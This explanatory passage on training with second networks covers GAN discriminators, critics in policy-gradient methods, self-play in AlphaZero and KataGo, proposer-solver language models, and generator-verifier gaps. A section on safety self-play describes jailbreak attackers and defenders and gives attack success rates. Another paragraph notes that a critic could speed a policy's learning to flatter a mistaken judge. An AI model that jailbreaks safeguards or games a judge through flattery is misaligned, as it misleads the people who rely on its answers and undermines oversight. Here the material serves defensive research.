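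Their method, DDO, starts with a trained generator and freezes a copy of it, whose images serve as the fakes. Let p_ref be the frozen copy's distribution and p_θ that of the copy still in training. The discriminator is then a formula:

d_θ(x) = p_θ(x) / (p_θ(x) + p_ref(x)) = σ(log[p_θ(x)/p_ref(x)])

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Training uses the ordinary discriminator objective, which raises d_θ on real images and lowers it on the frozen copy's images. The best discriminator is p/(p + p_ref), and the formula equals it only if p_θ = p. Training the discriminator therefore trains the generator, much as direct preference optimisation trains a language model without a separate reward model.

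After each round, the improved generator replaces the frozen copy. A round takes less than 1% of the original training, although the best results took dozens of rounds. The table shows Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images after an image-recognition network has processed them. The last column, also from Zheng and colleagues, is for a fast generator trained with a discriminator.

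| Images | Diffusion model | Same model after DDO | Network passes per image | One-pass generator trained with a discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 pixels | 1.85 | 1.30 | 35 | 1.40 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 pixels | 1.60 | 0.97 | 63 | 1.11 |
| ImageNet, 512×512 pixels | 1.96 | 1.26 | 63 | 1.37 |

An autoregressive model with two billion parameters also improved, from 4.74 to 1.79. In the CIFAR-10 test, continuing the original training instead of switching to DDO gave no improvement, so the gain there did not come from extra training alone. An older method that uses a separate discriminator during generation reached 1.64 on CIFAR-10 with 107 million parameters in total, while a single round of DDO reached 1.58 with 56 million. However, Zheng and colleagues selected the best-performing settings in each round, so the final scores are probably somewhat better than a single fixed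 recipe would produce.

This evidence suggests that a generator that can compute probabilities doesn't need a separate discriminator. The frozen copy is technically a second set of weights, but it is the same generator from one round earlier.

The last column of the table shows why discriminators have nevertheless returned. According to *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), diffusion models replaced GANs as the main way to generate high-quality images because their training is more stable and they cover more of the variety in the data. But they are slow because each image takes many passes through the network. Developers therefore train a faster student to imitate a diffusion model, and often use a discriminator to compare the student's images with real ones or with the teacher's. The one-pass generators in the table score slightly worse than the models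 trained with DDO, but need only a small fraction of the computation per image. The DDO formula requires a probability, which a generator that maps noise straight to an image usually can't provide.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation*, used a discriminator to help distil an eight-step image model (the teacher) into a two-step one (the student). They tried both photographs and the teacher's images as the "real" examples. The student's loss kept growing and its images had obvious artefacts when the examples were photographs, but with the teacher's images the loss levelled off and the student's images were clean. Liu and colleagues suggest that the discriminator could always recognise photographs by fine textures that diffusion models do not reproduce, so it had little need to detect faults that the student could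 correct. In the version that worked, the discriminator converted the difference between the teacher's images and the student's into a gradient.

### What a critic does to the policy gradient

A GAN's generator receives a gradient through the discriminator. The reward in reinforcement learning provides only a score. The policy gradient gets around this. Let π(y|h) be the probability that the policy chooses token y after the text h, and let R be the reward. The expected reward is the sum of π(y|h)R(y) over all possible tokens. Since ∇π = π∇log π, its gradient is

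∇E[R] = E[R ∇log π(y|h)]

Training can therefore sample tokens and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a policy is equally likely to choose a right answer, with a reward of 11, or a wrong one, with a reward of 10, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the right answer. Sampling the right answer gives a gradient estimate of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and sampling the wrong one gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. These average to the true gradient, 0.25, but each is at least twenty times as large in magnitude.

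Subtracting 10.5 from every reward removes the noise. A right answer then contributes 0.5 × 0.5 and a wrong one (−0.5) × (−0.5), which are both 0.25. The number subtracted is the baseline. Any baseline b that does not depend on the chosen token leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all tokens always add up to 1:

E[b ∇log π(y|h)] = b Σ π(y|h) ∇log π(y|h) = b ∇Σ π(y|h) = b ∇1 = 0

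The policy is the actor, and the critic supplies the baseline by predicting V(h), the expected reward given the text so far. Training uses the advantage, R − V(h), in place of the reward R. Unlike the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, this kind of critic writes no objections and does not affect the reward. If its predictions are poor, the gradient is noisier but still correct on average. The critic can also adjust its prediction as the policy writes an answer. V falls after a mistake, so the steps that follow get less of the blame for the low reward.

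Some versions rely more heavily on the critic, replacing part of the reward with its later predictions. A parameter λ controls how much is replaced. With λ = 1, only the actual reward counts. With a lower value, the actual reward has weight λⁿ for a token n places before the end, and the critic's predictions receive the remaining weight. This reduces noise further, but errors in the critic can now bias the gradient, and the policy may learn to produce text that the critic overrates.

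### Removing the critic and bringing it back

The critic for a language model is usually another large language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory needed for a 70-billion-parameter network at 140 gigabytes, and a separate critic would double that. Predicting the reward of a half-finished answer is also difficult, and a critic's early predictions can be poor enough to destabilise training.

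In 2024, researchers at DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. The policy writes a group of K answers to the same question, and the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a change only in how training uses the reward. The limits on the size of each update are the same as in the standard method with a critic. The group's mean includes R_i itself, so it is not strictly independent of the answer. But if training does not divide by the standard deviation, including R_i only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, (K − 1)/K.

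GRPO trains the policy on the same reward but replaces the critic with more samples from the policy, reducing the two models to one. Its drawbacks are that it needs several answers to each question and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) calculate how slowly larger groups improve the baseline. For a question that the policy answers correctly half the time, doubling the group from 8 answers to 16 reduces the typical error in the baseline only from 0.19 to 0.13.

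Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, attribute the instability of critics to faults in the usual recipes. They trained a model on 1,460 mathematical problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached a reward of nearly 100%. With the standard recipe, the reward rose and then collapsed. A different limit on the size of updates fixed this at λ = 1, but training became unstable again at λ = 0.99, when the critic's predictions began to replace the reward. Training stabilised once they confined those predictions to the range of possible rewards. They also trained the critic on actual final rewards and stopped rescaling the advantages in every batch, because the rescaling had amplified noise when the policy had little left to learn.

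They then compared the improved critic with a group baseline on about 40,300 problems. The critic method used one answer per question, while the group method used 16 but covered fewer questions, so both used the same total number of answers. The critic method gave better results, and did so again with a 30-billion-parameter model. With the base version of that model, the two methods were about equal.

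Some earlier evidence against critics may be due to the choice of λ. Venkatraman and colleagues note that the report on DeepSeek-R1, the model that did most to popularise training without a critic, compared only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 for long answers. At λ = 0.95, the final reward's weight for a token 200 places before the end is less than 1/25,000. Venkatraman and colleagues tried λ = 0.999888, which keeps about 40% of the weight over 8,192 tokens, and got significantly higher rewards than with λ = 1.

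A critic can also use information that the policy must not see. The proof about baselines still holds if b depends on an answer key, because the key does not change with the token the policy chooses. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to solve Sudoku puzzles while its critic saw the completed grid. This critic did better than the group mean, which did better than an ordinary critic. In another task, predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, the critic saw the policy's three other answers to the same question and their rewards, and it again outperformed both alternatives.

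The critic does not pass the completed grid on to the policy. With λ = 1, showing the critic the grid leaves the average gradient unchanged, and the policy learns faster only because the gradient is less noisy. This can make a large practical difference, but it does not always. Qi and colleagues found that showing the critic the reference answers helped on the large set of problems but led to earlier overfitting on the small one. When they showed it the written criteria a judge used to score open-ended answers, the critic's predictions improved but the policy did not.

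Venkatraman and colleagues also tested a mixture of the two baselines that shifts weight from the group mean to the critic as the critic's predictions improve. The mixture beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks, but did worse than the group mean alone on Sudoku.

Both studies equalised the number of answers but did not count the critic's own computation. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) also reports that methods with a critic use samples more efficiently. Critics therefore seem to get more out of each answer, but these experiments do not show that a model with a critic outperforms a single model given the same total computation.

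### The generator as an actor that cannot affect its reward

*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) showed that a GAN is a modified actor-critic method. In its construction, the actor draws an image, and the environment randomly shows the critic either that image or a real one. The critic predicts the reward, which is 1 for a real image and 0 for the actor's, so it acts as a discriminator. The actor cannot see the real image, since otherwise it could copy it. With a few adjustments to the training objectives, this setup is exactly equivalent to a GAN.

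The one important difference is that a GAN's actor cannot affect its reward. The environment's random choice determines the reward, so no drawing gets a higher reward than any other on average, and the true policy gradient is always zero. The critic still learns which features go with a high reward. In the digit example, an 8 is more likely to be real, so the critic predicts a higher reward for 8s and the actor draws more of them. That makes 8s less likely to be real, and the critic has to lower its prediction. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a better answer does get a higher reward, so the critic doesn't have to lower its prediction for this reason when the actor improves.

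The critic's mistakes also matter more in a GAN. An actor-critic method with λ = 1 learns from the actual reward, so a bad critic only adds noise, whereas a GAN's generator learns only from the discriminator. Techniques do not always transfer between the two designs. Actor-critic methods often train the critic on a store of past actions, but when Pfau and Vinyals tried this with a GAN's past images, they could not get correct samples even for simple distributions.

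The outside information comes from real images in GANs and from the reward in actor-critic methods, and the second network turns it into a more useful gradient. DDO and GRPO show that the first network can often learn from the same source directly. A separate network can still make training possible or more efficient, as with one-pass image generators and long puzzles.

Neither the discriminator nor the critic is a safeguard against a misleading model. At a GAN's equilibrium, the discriminator can't tell real images from generated ones and outputs ½ for every image. An accurate critic predicts the reward the policy will receive, including any reward the judge gives by mistake. If the judge gives flattering answers high rewards, the critic will correctly predict those rewards, and by reducing noise it may help the policy learn to flatter sooner.

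## An opponent made from the same model: self-play

A discriminator or critic is usually a second network with its own weights. In self-play, one network plays both sides of a game and learns from the results. Since there is only one model, any benefit must come from the contest itself. Playing against itself gives the model practice at the right level of difficulty, but it can fail to expose weaknesses that both sides share.

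### How AlphaZero learned from its own games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from their rules alone. Given a board position, its network outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result. Before every move, a tree search simulates many continuations of the game. The search favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. It returns a new set of probabilities, π, based on how often it tried each move.

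The search chooses moves for both players until the game ends. The rules then fix the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Positions from the game become training examples with π and z as their targets, and training lowers

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term moves v towards the actual result, the second moves p towards the search's probabilities, and the third keeps the weights θ small. Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 60% and a quiet move 10%, but the search finds that the capture loses a piece, so it gives the quiet move 80%. Training then raises the network's probability for the quiet move, and the next search starts from a better guess.

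Both players use the latest weights, so the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner and the two stay evenly matched. A one-sided contest teaches little, because a beginner who loses every game to a champion gets the same result whatever move it tries. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of a player's results is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of winning. The variance is 0.25 for evenly matched players and about 0.01 for a player who wins 1% of the time.

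AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. During training, 5,000 processors generated games and only 64 trained the networks.

The opponent in these games had no information that the learner lacked. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and self-play is a way of using computation to find it. The rules also determine who won, so AlphaZero had no judge whose mistakes it could exploit.

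### Where the latest opponent is not enough

In rock-paper-scissors, a player that trains against its latest version cycles through the same three strategies. If it starts by always choosing rock, it learns to beat itself with paper, then to beat paper with scissors, and then scissors with rock. Each version always beats the one before, but the fourth is identical to the first. This happens because the game is non-transitive, meaning that scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, but scissors loses to rock.

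Choosing each move at random a third of the time avoids this problem. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, rock scores 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 on average against this player, and so do paper and scissors, so an opponent gains nothing by studying the player. A player who always makes the same move loses every round to an opponent who knows it, and an uneven mixture can also be exploited. For example, against a player who chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, paper scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round on average.

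When both players use the even mixture, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. Training can approach this equilibrium by using the whole history of opponents instead of only the latest one. If each new choice is the best reply to the average of all earlier choices, the share of each move approaches one third. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium.

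DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, used a league of players for this reason. Its main agents trained against past players as well as current ones. The league also included exploiters, agents that trained to find weaknesses in the others and did not need to be good all-round players. The main agents then had to play against the exploiters, which pushed them to correct those weaknesses. Wang and colleagues suggest that such populations may be more robust than ordinary self-play, though they need more computation.

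Go might seem not to need this precaution, because both players see the whole board and move in turn, so a perfect player could safely follow one fixed strategy. Nobody can calculate that strategy, but some researchers had argued that play in real games becomes more transitive as skill increases. If so, a program that beats professionals should rarely lose to a player that amateurs can beat.

### A separately trained adversary in Go

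Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a separate network, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own side of each game. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. To avoid hopeless games at the start, the researchers first matched the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved to stronger ones as it improved.

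The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too soon. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A hand-written rule stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained another adversary against the patched program. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It also won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move (a measure of how much it searches), a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour, an unpatched KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

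Human amateurs could beat the adversary, but it beat KataGo because KataGo misjudged the safety of certain ring-shaped groups of stones. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

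In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of self-play games from positions that exposed the weakness. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it recovered after more training against the new networks. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later networks trained with this defence and tested two others. The first was nine rounds of alternating training, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the latest KataGo. The second was a new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's architecture caused the weakness. The table combines these results with those of Wang and colleagues.

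| Program under attack | Visits per move | Win rate of an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, with the hand-written rule | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on weak positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of alternating training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

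The defences made attacks harder, and so did more search. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, gives the adversary a win rate of only 27% against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. However, the last adversary in the alternating training had used only 26% as much computation as the program it attacked. KataGo could learn to beat any fixed adversary with little computation, but this did not protect it from the next one.

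In a comment on the forum version of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer attributes the weakness to a lack of examples. Ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play and come in a vast number of variations, so the network doesn't learn them well. An adversary settles on one variation that works and doesn't find the others. Both sides in self-play misjudge these groups in the same way, so neither learns to steer the game towards them.

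KataGo had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days without correcting the fault, while the adversary that exposed it trained for about 2,200. More self-play was therefore a poor substitute for an opponent with a different objective. The adversary also had a different starting point, different training games and access to KataGo's predictions, so the experiment does not show that it needed separate weights. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the fault but do not rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

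The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers have continued training, and they added another very strong network in April 2026, so the results do not show whether current versions have the same weakness.

### Language models that set their own problems

Most language tasks have no rules that decide who won. Researchers have adapted self-play to them by having one model act as both a proposer, which sets problems, and a solver, which attempts them. This setup needs a source of correct answers.

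*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that runs Python code. In one type of task, the proposer reads a few of its earlier tasks, then writes a function and an input. The program runs the function to get the correct output, which the solver has to predict from the function and the input. The proposer can therefore set a problem without knowing the answer. In other tasks, the solver has to work out the input or the function.

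The solver's reward depends on whether its answer is correct. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Training raised the average scores of coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The method also outperformed earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-written examples, by an average of 1.8 points across coding and mathematics.

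Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, took answers from documents instead, which allows questions on any subject. The proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer from the passage. The solver gets only the question. The proposer's reward depends on the variance of the solver's results, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

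reward = exp(−(variance − 0.25)² / 0.02)

This reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, as in a game between equal players. *Absolute Zero* instead gives its highest reward for problems the solver rarely solves. The table compares the two rewards for a solver that makes eight attempts.

| Correct attempts | Proposer's reward in *Absolute Zero* | Proposer's reward in *SPICE* |
|---|---|---|
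| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.37 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.37 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0.04 |

Training with documents raised Qwen3-4B's average score on tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 35.8% to 44.9%. Three other models gained between 5.7 and 11.9 points. Both the proposer and the solver improved. An early version of the solver correctly answered 55% of the early proposer's questions but only 35% of the later proposer's. The later solver correctly answered 85% of the early proposer's questions.

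Liu, Jin and colleagues also tried a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, as the proposer, without training it. All four models improved less with this proposer than with the one that shared their weights and trained alongside them. For setting practice problems, adapting to the learner helped more than the larger model's extra ability.

### Where self-play stalls without outside evidence

R-Zero, another method from 2025, has the model write its own questions without using documents. In all four comparisons, it improved models less than *SPICE* did. Liu, Jin and colleagues give two reasons why self-play without outside evidence tends to stall. Factual errors in the questions and answers accumulate as the model trains on them, and a proposer that knows only what the solver knows has difficulty writing questions that challenge it.

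A reward for difficulty can make the first problem worse. If the answer key is wrong, a solver that is usually right will rarely match it, and an easy question will look hard. The proposer may then get a higher reward for a mistake than for a good question. Chess doesn't have this problem because its rules always determine the correct result. More computation can work out what follows from those rules, but it can't supply a fact about the world that the model never learned.

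*Survive or Collapse* (2026) examined this problem by changing the checks on the proposer's tasks separately from the rewards. The solver had to predict the output of short programs, and a check normally kept tasks out of the training data unless their code ran properly. Without the check, training collapsed irreversibly under every reward design tested. Basing the proposer's reward on verified answers did not prevent the collapse, and made it faster when the solver's own reward did not depend on verified answers.

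Several later methods therefore build in an outside check. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification, to train a model to write Rust code. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has the proposer describe an optimisation problem in words and write code that calls a mathematical solver. In its other role, the model sees only the description. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and a solver from the same starting model and relies on a search tool for evidence.

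A model with a reliable source of answers may still lack good problems. *The Token Games* (2026) had models set puzzles for one another. GPT-5.5 won 97.6% of its rounds as a solver but only 38.2% as a proposer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 1.8% as a proposer. Better solvers were generally better proposers, but most models were much worse at setting difficult puzzles than at solving them. These models had not trained on the contest, so the results show how good a curriculum might be at the start of training, but not how much training could improve it.

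### Attackers and defenders for safety

Safety training can use self-play to prepare a model for jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both attacker and defender, a method they call Self-RedTeam. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. The defender responds to the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model checks whether the request and the response are harmful and whether the defender refused. Under the main rewards, the attacker gains when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and the defender loses the same amount.

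The researchers proved that, at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified version of this game, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The proof assumes that refusals always score zero and unsafe responses score below zero. If some prompt produced an unsafe response, the attacker could use it to push the defender's score below zero. The defender would then do better by refusing, so the players could not have been at an equilibrium. But "safe" here means safe according to the judge, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. KataGo's self-play also had an unexploitable equilibrium in theory, but its training did not reach it.

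Training against an opponent that also learns reduced harmful responses more than training against fixed attacks. On one set of disguised harmful requests, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful responses to 74.2% before this training. Training only as a defender against fixed attacks reduced the figure to 50.5%, and self-play reduced it to 37.2%. In a timing test on another model, the two methods took about equally long. Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. However, a method that plans attacks over several turns succeeded against the trained 14-billion-parameter model in 66% of cases, down from 76%.

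Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the two roles should not share weights, because a model that can write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender. They also object to fully opposed rewards, because an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. In their method, AdvGame, a separate attacker is rewarded for getting the defender to comply with harmful requests or deflect harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of harmful prompts.

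| Training method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam, shared weights | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame variant closest to Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Full AdvGame, attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Separate weights explain at most part of this improvement. The closest variant also changed the attacker's reward. The full method went further by having its judge compare pairs of responses instead of scoring each one, and by generating training data with a running average of recent weights. Successful attacks increased more when either of these two changes was removed than when the attacker was left untrained. Training the attacker still made a clear difference on two of the three sets.

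A separate attacker can also become repetitive. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender in alternation and found that the attacks became less varied, which may leave the defender vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks. The Go adversaries similarly settled on one variation of a weakness and left the rest for later attackers.

The full AdvGame defender also did well against attacks that adapt to their target. One such method succeeded 7.2% of the time, compared with 45.0% against the original model. The Go programs too had learned to beat the adversaries in their training, but researchers found their remaining weaknesses only through a harder test, in which they froze the finished program and trained a new adversary against it.

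## When checking is easier than producing

Self-play works best when the rules of a game or the result of running Python code can determine who was right. Most tasks have no such test, so training and oversight often depend on one model checking another's work. This is most useful when checking the work is easier than doing it, and the difference in difficulty is called the generator-verifier gap.

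Suppose the task is to choose some of 40 large whole numbers so that they add up to a given total. There are 2⁴⁰ possible selections, about 1.1 trillion. Some methods avoid trying them all, but every known method becomes exponentially slower as the list and the numbers grow. Checking a proposed selection takes at most 39 additions. Someone who could never find the answer can therefore still recognise it, and can reject a wrong selection however persuasively someone argues for it.

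Checking is no longer easier if the claim is that no selection adds up to the total, because there is no selection to check and mathematicians know of no short proof that works for every such list. Checking can even be harder than producing. Someone who multiplies two large primes knows that the product has exactly two prime factors, but a checker who sees only the product may have to factor it to confirm this. A programmer can quickly hide a harmful function behind a secret password, and a reviewer may search for days without finding it.

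### Computing costs and learning costs

In the number puzzle, the solver and the checker both know all the rules, so the gap between them is in how much computation they need. A model that has to learn a task from examples may face a different gap, in how many examples it needs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a maze. A model can learn to recognise good routes from a few examples in which routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall rank above all others. Learning to walk the maze directly from examples takes many more, because the examples have to show the best direction at every cell, which could mean 400 separate directions in a maze of 20 by 20 cells. A model that has learned to recognise good routes can instead find the directions by searching, which requires computation but no further examples.

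With enough computation, a solver could do the number puzzle without a checker's help. But a model that has seen too few of people's judgements of summaries can't work out which ones they like, however much computation it has.

### Rewriting the reward model as a policy

To teach a language model what people like, developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores complete answers. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model, called the policy, to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Its derivation suggests that a separate reward model should be unnecessary.

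Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x. A standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

Pr[people prefer y₁ to y₂] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The reinforcement learning stage looks for the policy π that maximises the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage:

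E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy can take any form, the best one is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean scoring every possible answer, but DPO avoids this. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

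Both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The preference model then contains only probabilities that the policy and the reference can calculate:

Pr[people prefer y₁ to y₂] = σ(β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)])

DPO adjusts the policy π to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of the other. The scores then differ by log 4, so the policy implies an 80% chance that people prefer the first answer.

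Swamy and colleagues proved that two-stage training and DPO reach the same solution under idealised conditions. The reward models and the policies must be able to represent the same scores, both methods must optimise perfectly, and the network must be able to represent the best policy. The result holds for any number of comparisons. By the data processing inequality, a reward model trained on the comparisons contains no more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and sampling more answers from the policy adds none.

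### Why training in two stages still wins

Swamy and colleagues note that the most capable models nearly always learn in two stages, and several earlier comparisons found that this works better. To find out why, they trained open Pythia models to summarise online posts.

The two methods were kept as similar as possible. The reward model started from the same weights as the policy, learned from the same comparisons and had only one additional layer. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranked them. The highest- and lowest-ranked summaries formed a new comparison for training the policy with DPO. Both versions used the same training algorithm and the same number of updates. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the difference stayed about the same when smaller fractions of the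 data were used. A round of training with the reward model also improved a policy that had already completed DPO on the same comparisons, and improved it more than a second pass of DPO did.

Although the updates were equal, the two-stage version used more computing because it also had to train the reward model and to write and score 25 summaries per post. The experiment is therefore not a strict test of reduction in terms of resources. But it shows that a model with no additional information about people's preferences can still help, and Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for this.

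One explanation is that a policy learns more from feedback on its own current answers than on older ones. But in this experiment the feedback came from a reward model trained on the older answers, so it contained no new human judgements. Redundant examples can still save computation, just as filling in more cells makes a Sudoku easier even if it already has only one solution. If that saving were the reason, more such examples should have helped further, but the policy barely improved when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts and had the reward model label the new answers.

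Other researchers had suggested that DPO is worse at keeping the policy close to the reference. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but their two versions differed even though both used the same penalty. They also tested whether reward models simply make better use of varied data. When they drew every comparison from a single policy, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, a reward model still improved a policy already trained with DPO.

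The next explanation, that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers, could not fully explain the reward model's advantage. The reward model was better than the policy's own implied scores at picking the best of many new summaries, but it was also more accurate on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind. Starting from the same weights and learning from the same data, the same network scored summaries more accurately when it learned to score them whole than when the score was built up from the policy's token probabilities.

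Swamy and colleagues attribute this to a generator-verifier gap in learning. A reward model has to recognise a good summary once it is complete, whereas a policy has to choose each word by looking ahead to everything that could follow. In the simplest case, with β = 1 and no reference policy, the value it needs for token a after text s is

Q(s, a) = log Σ exp(r(x, y))

where the sum covers every complete answer y that begins with s and a. DPO has to learn Q from the comparisons. The two-stage method learns r, which may be much simpler, and then uses computation to get from r to Q. Each determines the other, apart from constants that make no difference to the policy, but getting from a score to a policy requires reinforcement learning, while reading a score off a policy takes only logarithms.

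This explanation also requires that neural networks learn simpler functions from fewer examples, which earlier research supports. The reward model then limits the search to policies that would be best under some fairly simple score. Swamy and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, one-stage training would do equally well if it were limited to the same policies. They know of no practical way to limit it without learning a reward model first.

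Their results on summaries fit this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best summary nearly as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and much larger ones did no better, so recognising a good summary seems fairly simple.

They then closed the gap between checking and producing in two ways. First, they asked for summaries of only two words, which require almost no looking ahead. Training with a reward model then raised the win rate by only about one percentage point. Second, they replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. An exact checker would have to contain the reference summaries, and a generator with access to them could copy them. The reward model gave no improvement here. Another pass of DPO gave a slight one, so the policy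 had not reached its limit.

The ROUGE-L result is the more convincing of the two, because two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. Both results come from one family of models and one kind of task. The account also predicts that the advantage grows on tasks that require more planning and vanishes with unlimited comparisons, but these experiments tested neither prediction. If the account is right, the scorer is valuable because it learns an easier function of the same data, and it doesn't need knowledge that the policy lacks.

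### Models that check their own answers

If a model is better at checking answers than at producing them, it can improve by training on those of its own answers that pass its checks. One way to measure the gap is to see how much these checks raise accuracy. Let a be the share of the model's answers that are right, t the share of right answers it accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then

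accuracy of accepted answers = at / (at + (1 − a)f)

and the gap is this figure minus a. A model that is right half the time and accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones raises its accuracy from 50% to 67%, a gap of 17 points. If it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero, and if it prefers the wrong ones, the gap is negative. The proof writer that Shao and colleagues first tried came close to accepting everything, so its checks could add little.

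Training on the accepted answers lets the model give the better answers at the first attempt. If checking errors were independent from round to round and equally frequent, each repetition would double the odds of a right answer, and accuracy would rise from 67% to 80% and then 89%. But if the model accepts the same wrong answers every time, the first round removes all the mistakes it can detect, and accuracy stays at 67%. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which improvement similarly slows as the gap between solving and checking narrows, and may stop before the gap reaches zero. In its experiments with a small Phi model on mathematics, accuracy rose while the uncertainty of the model's answers fell.

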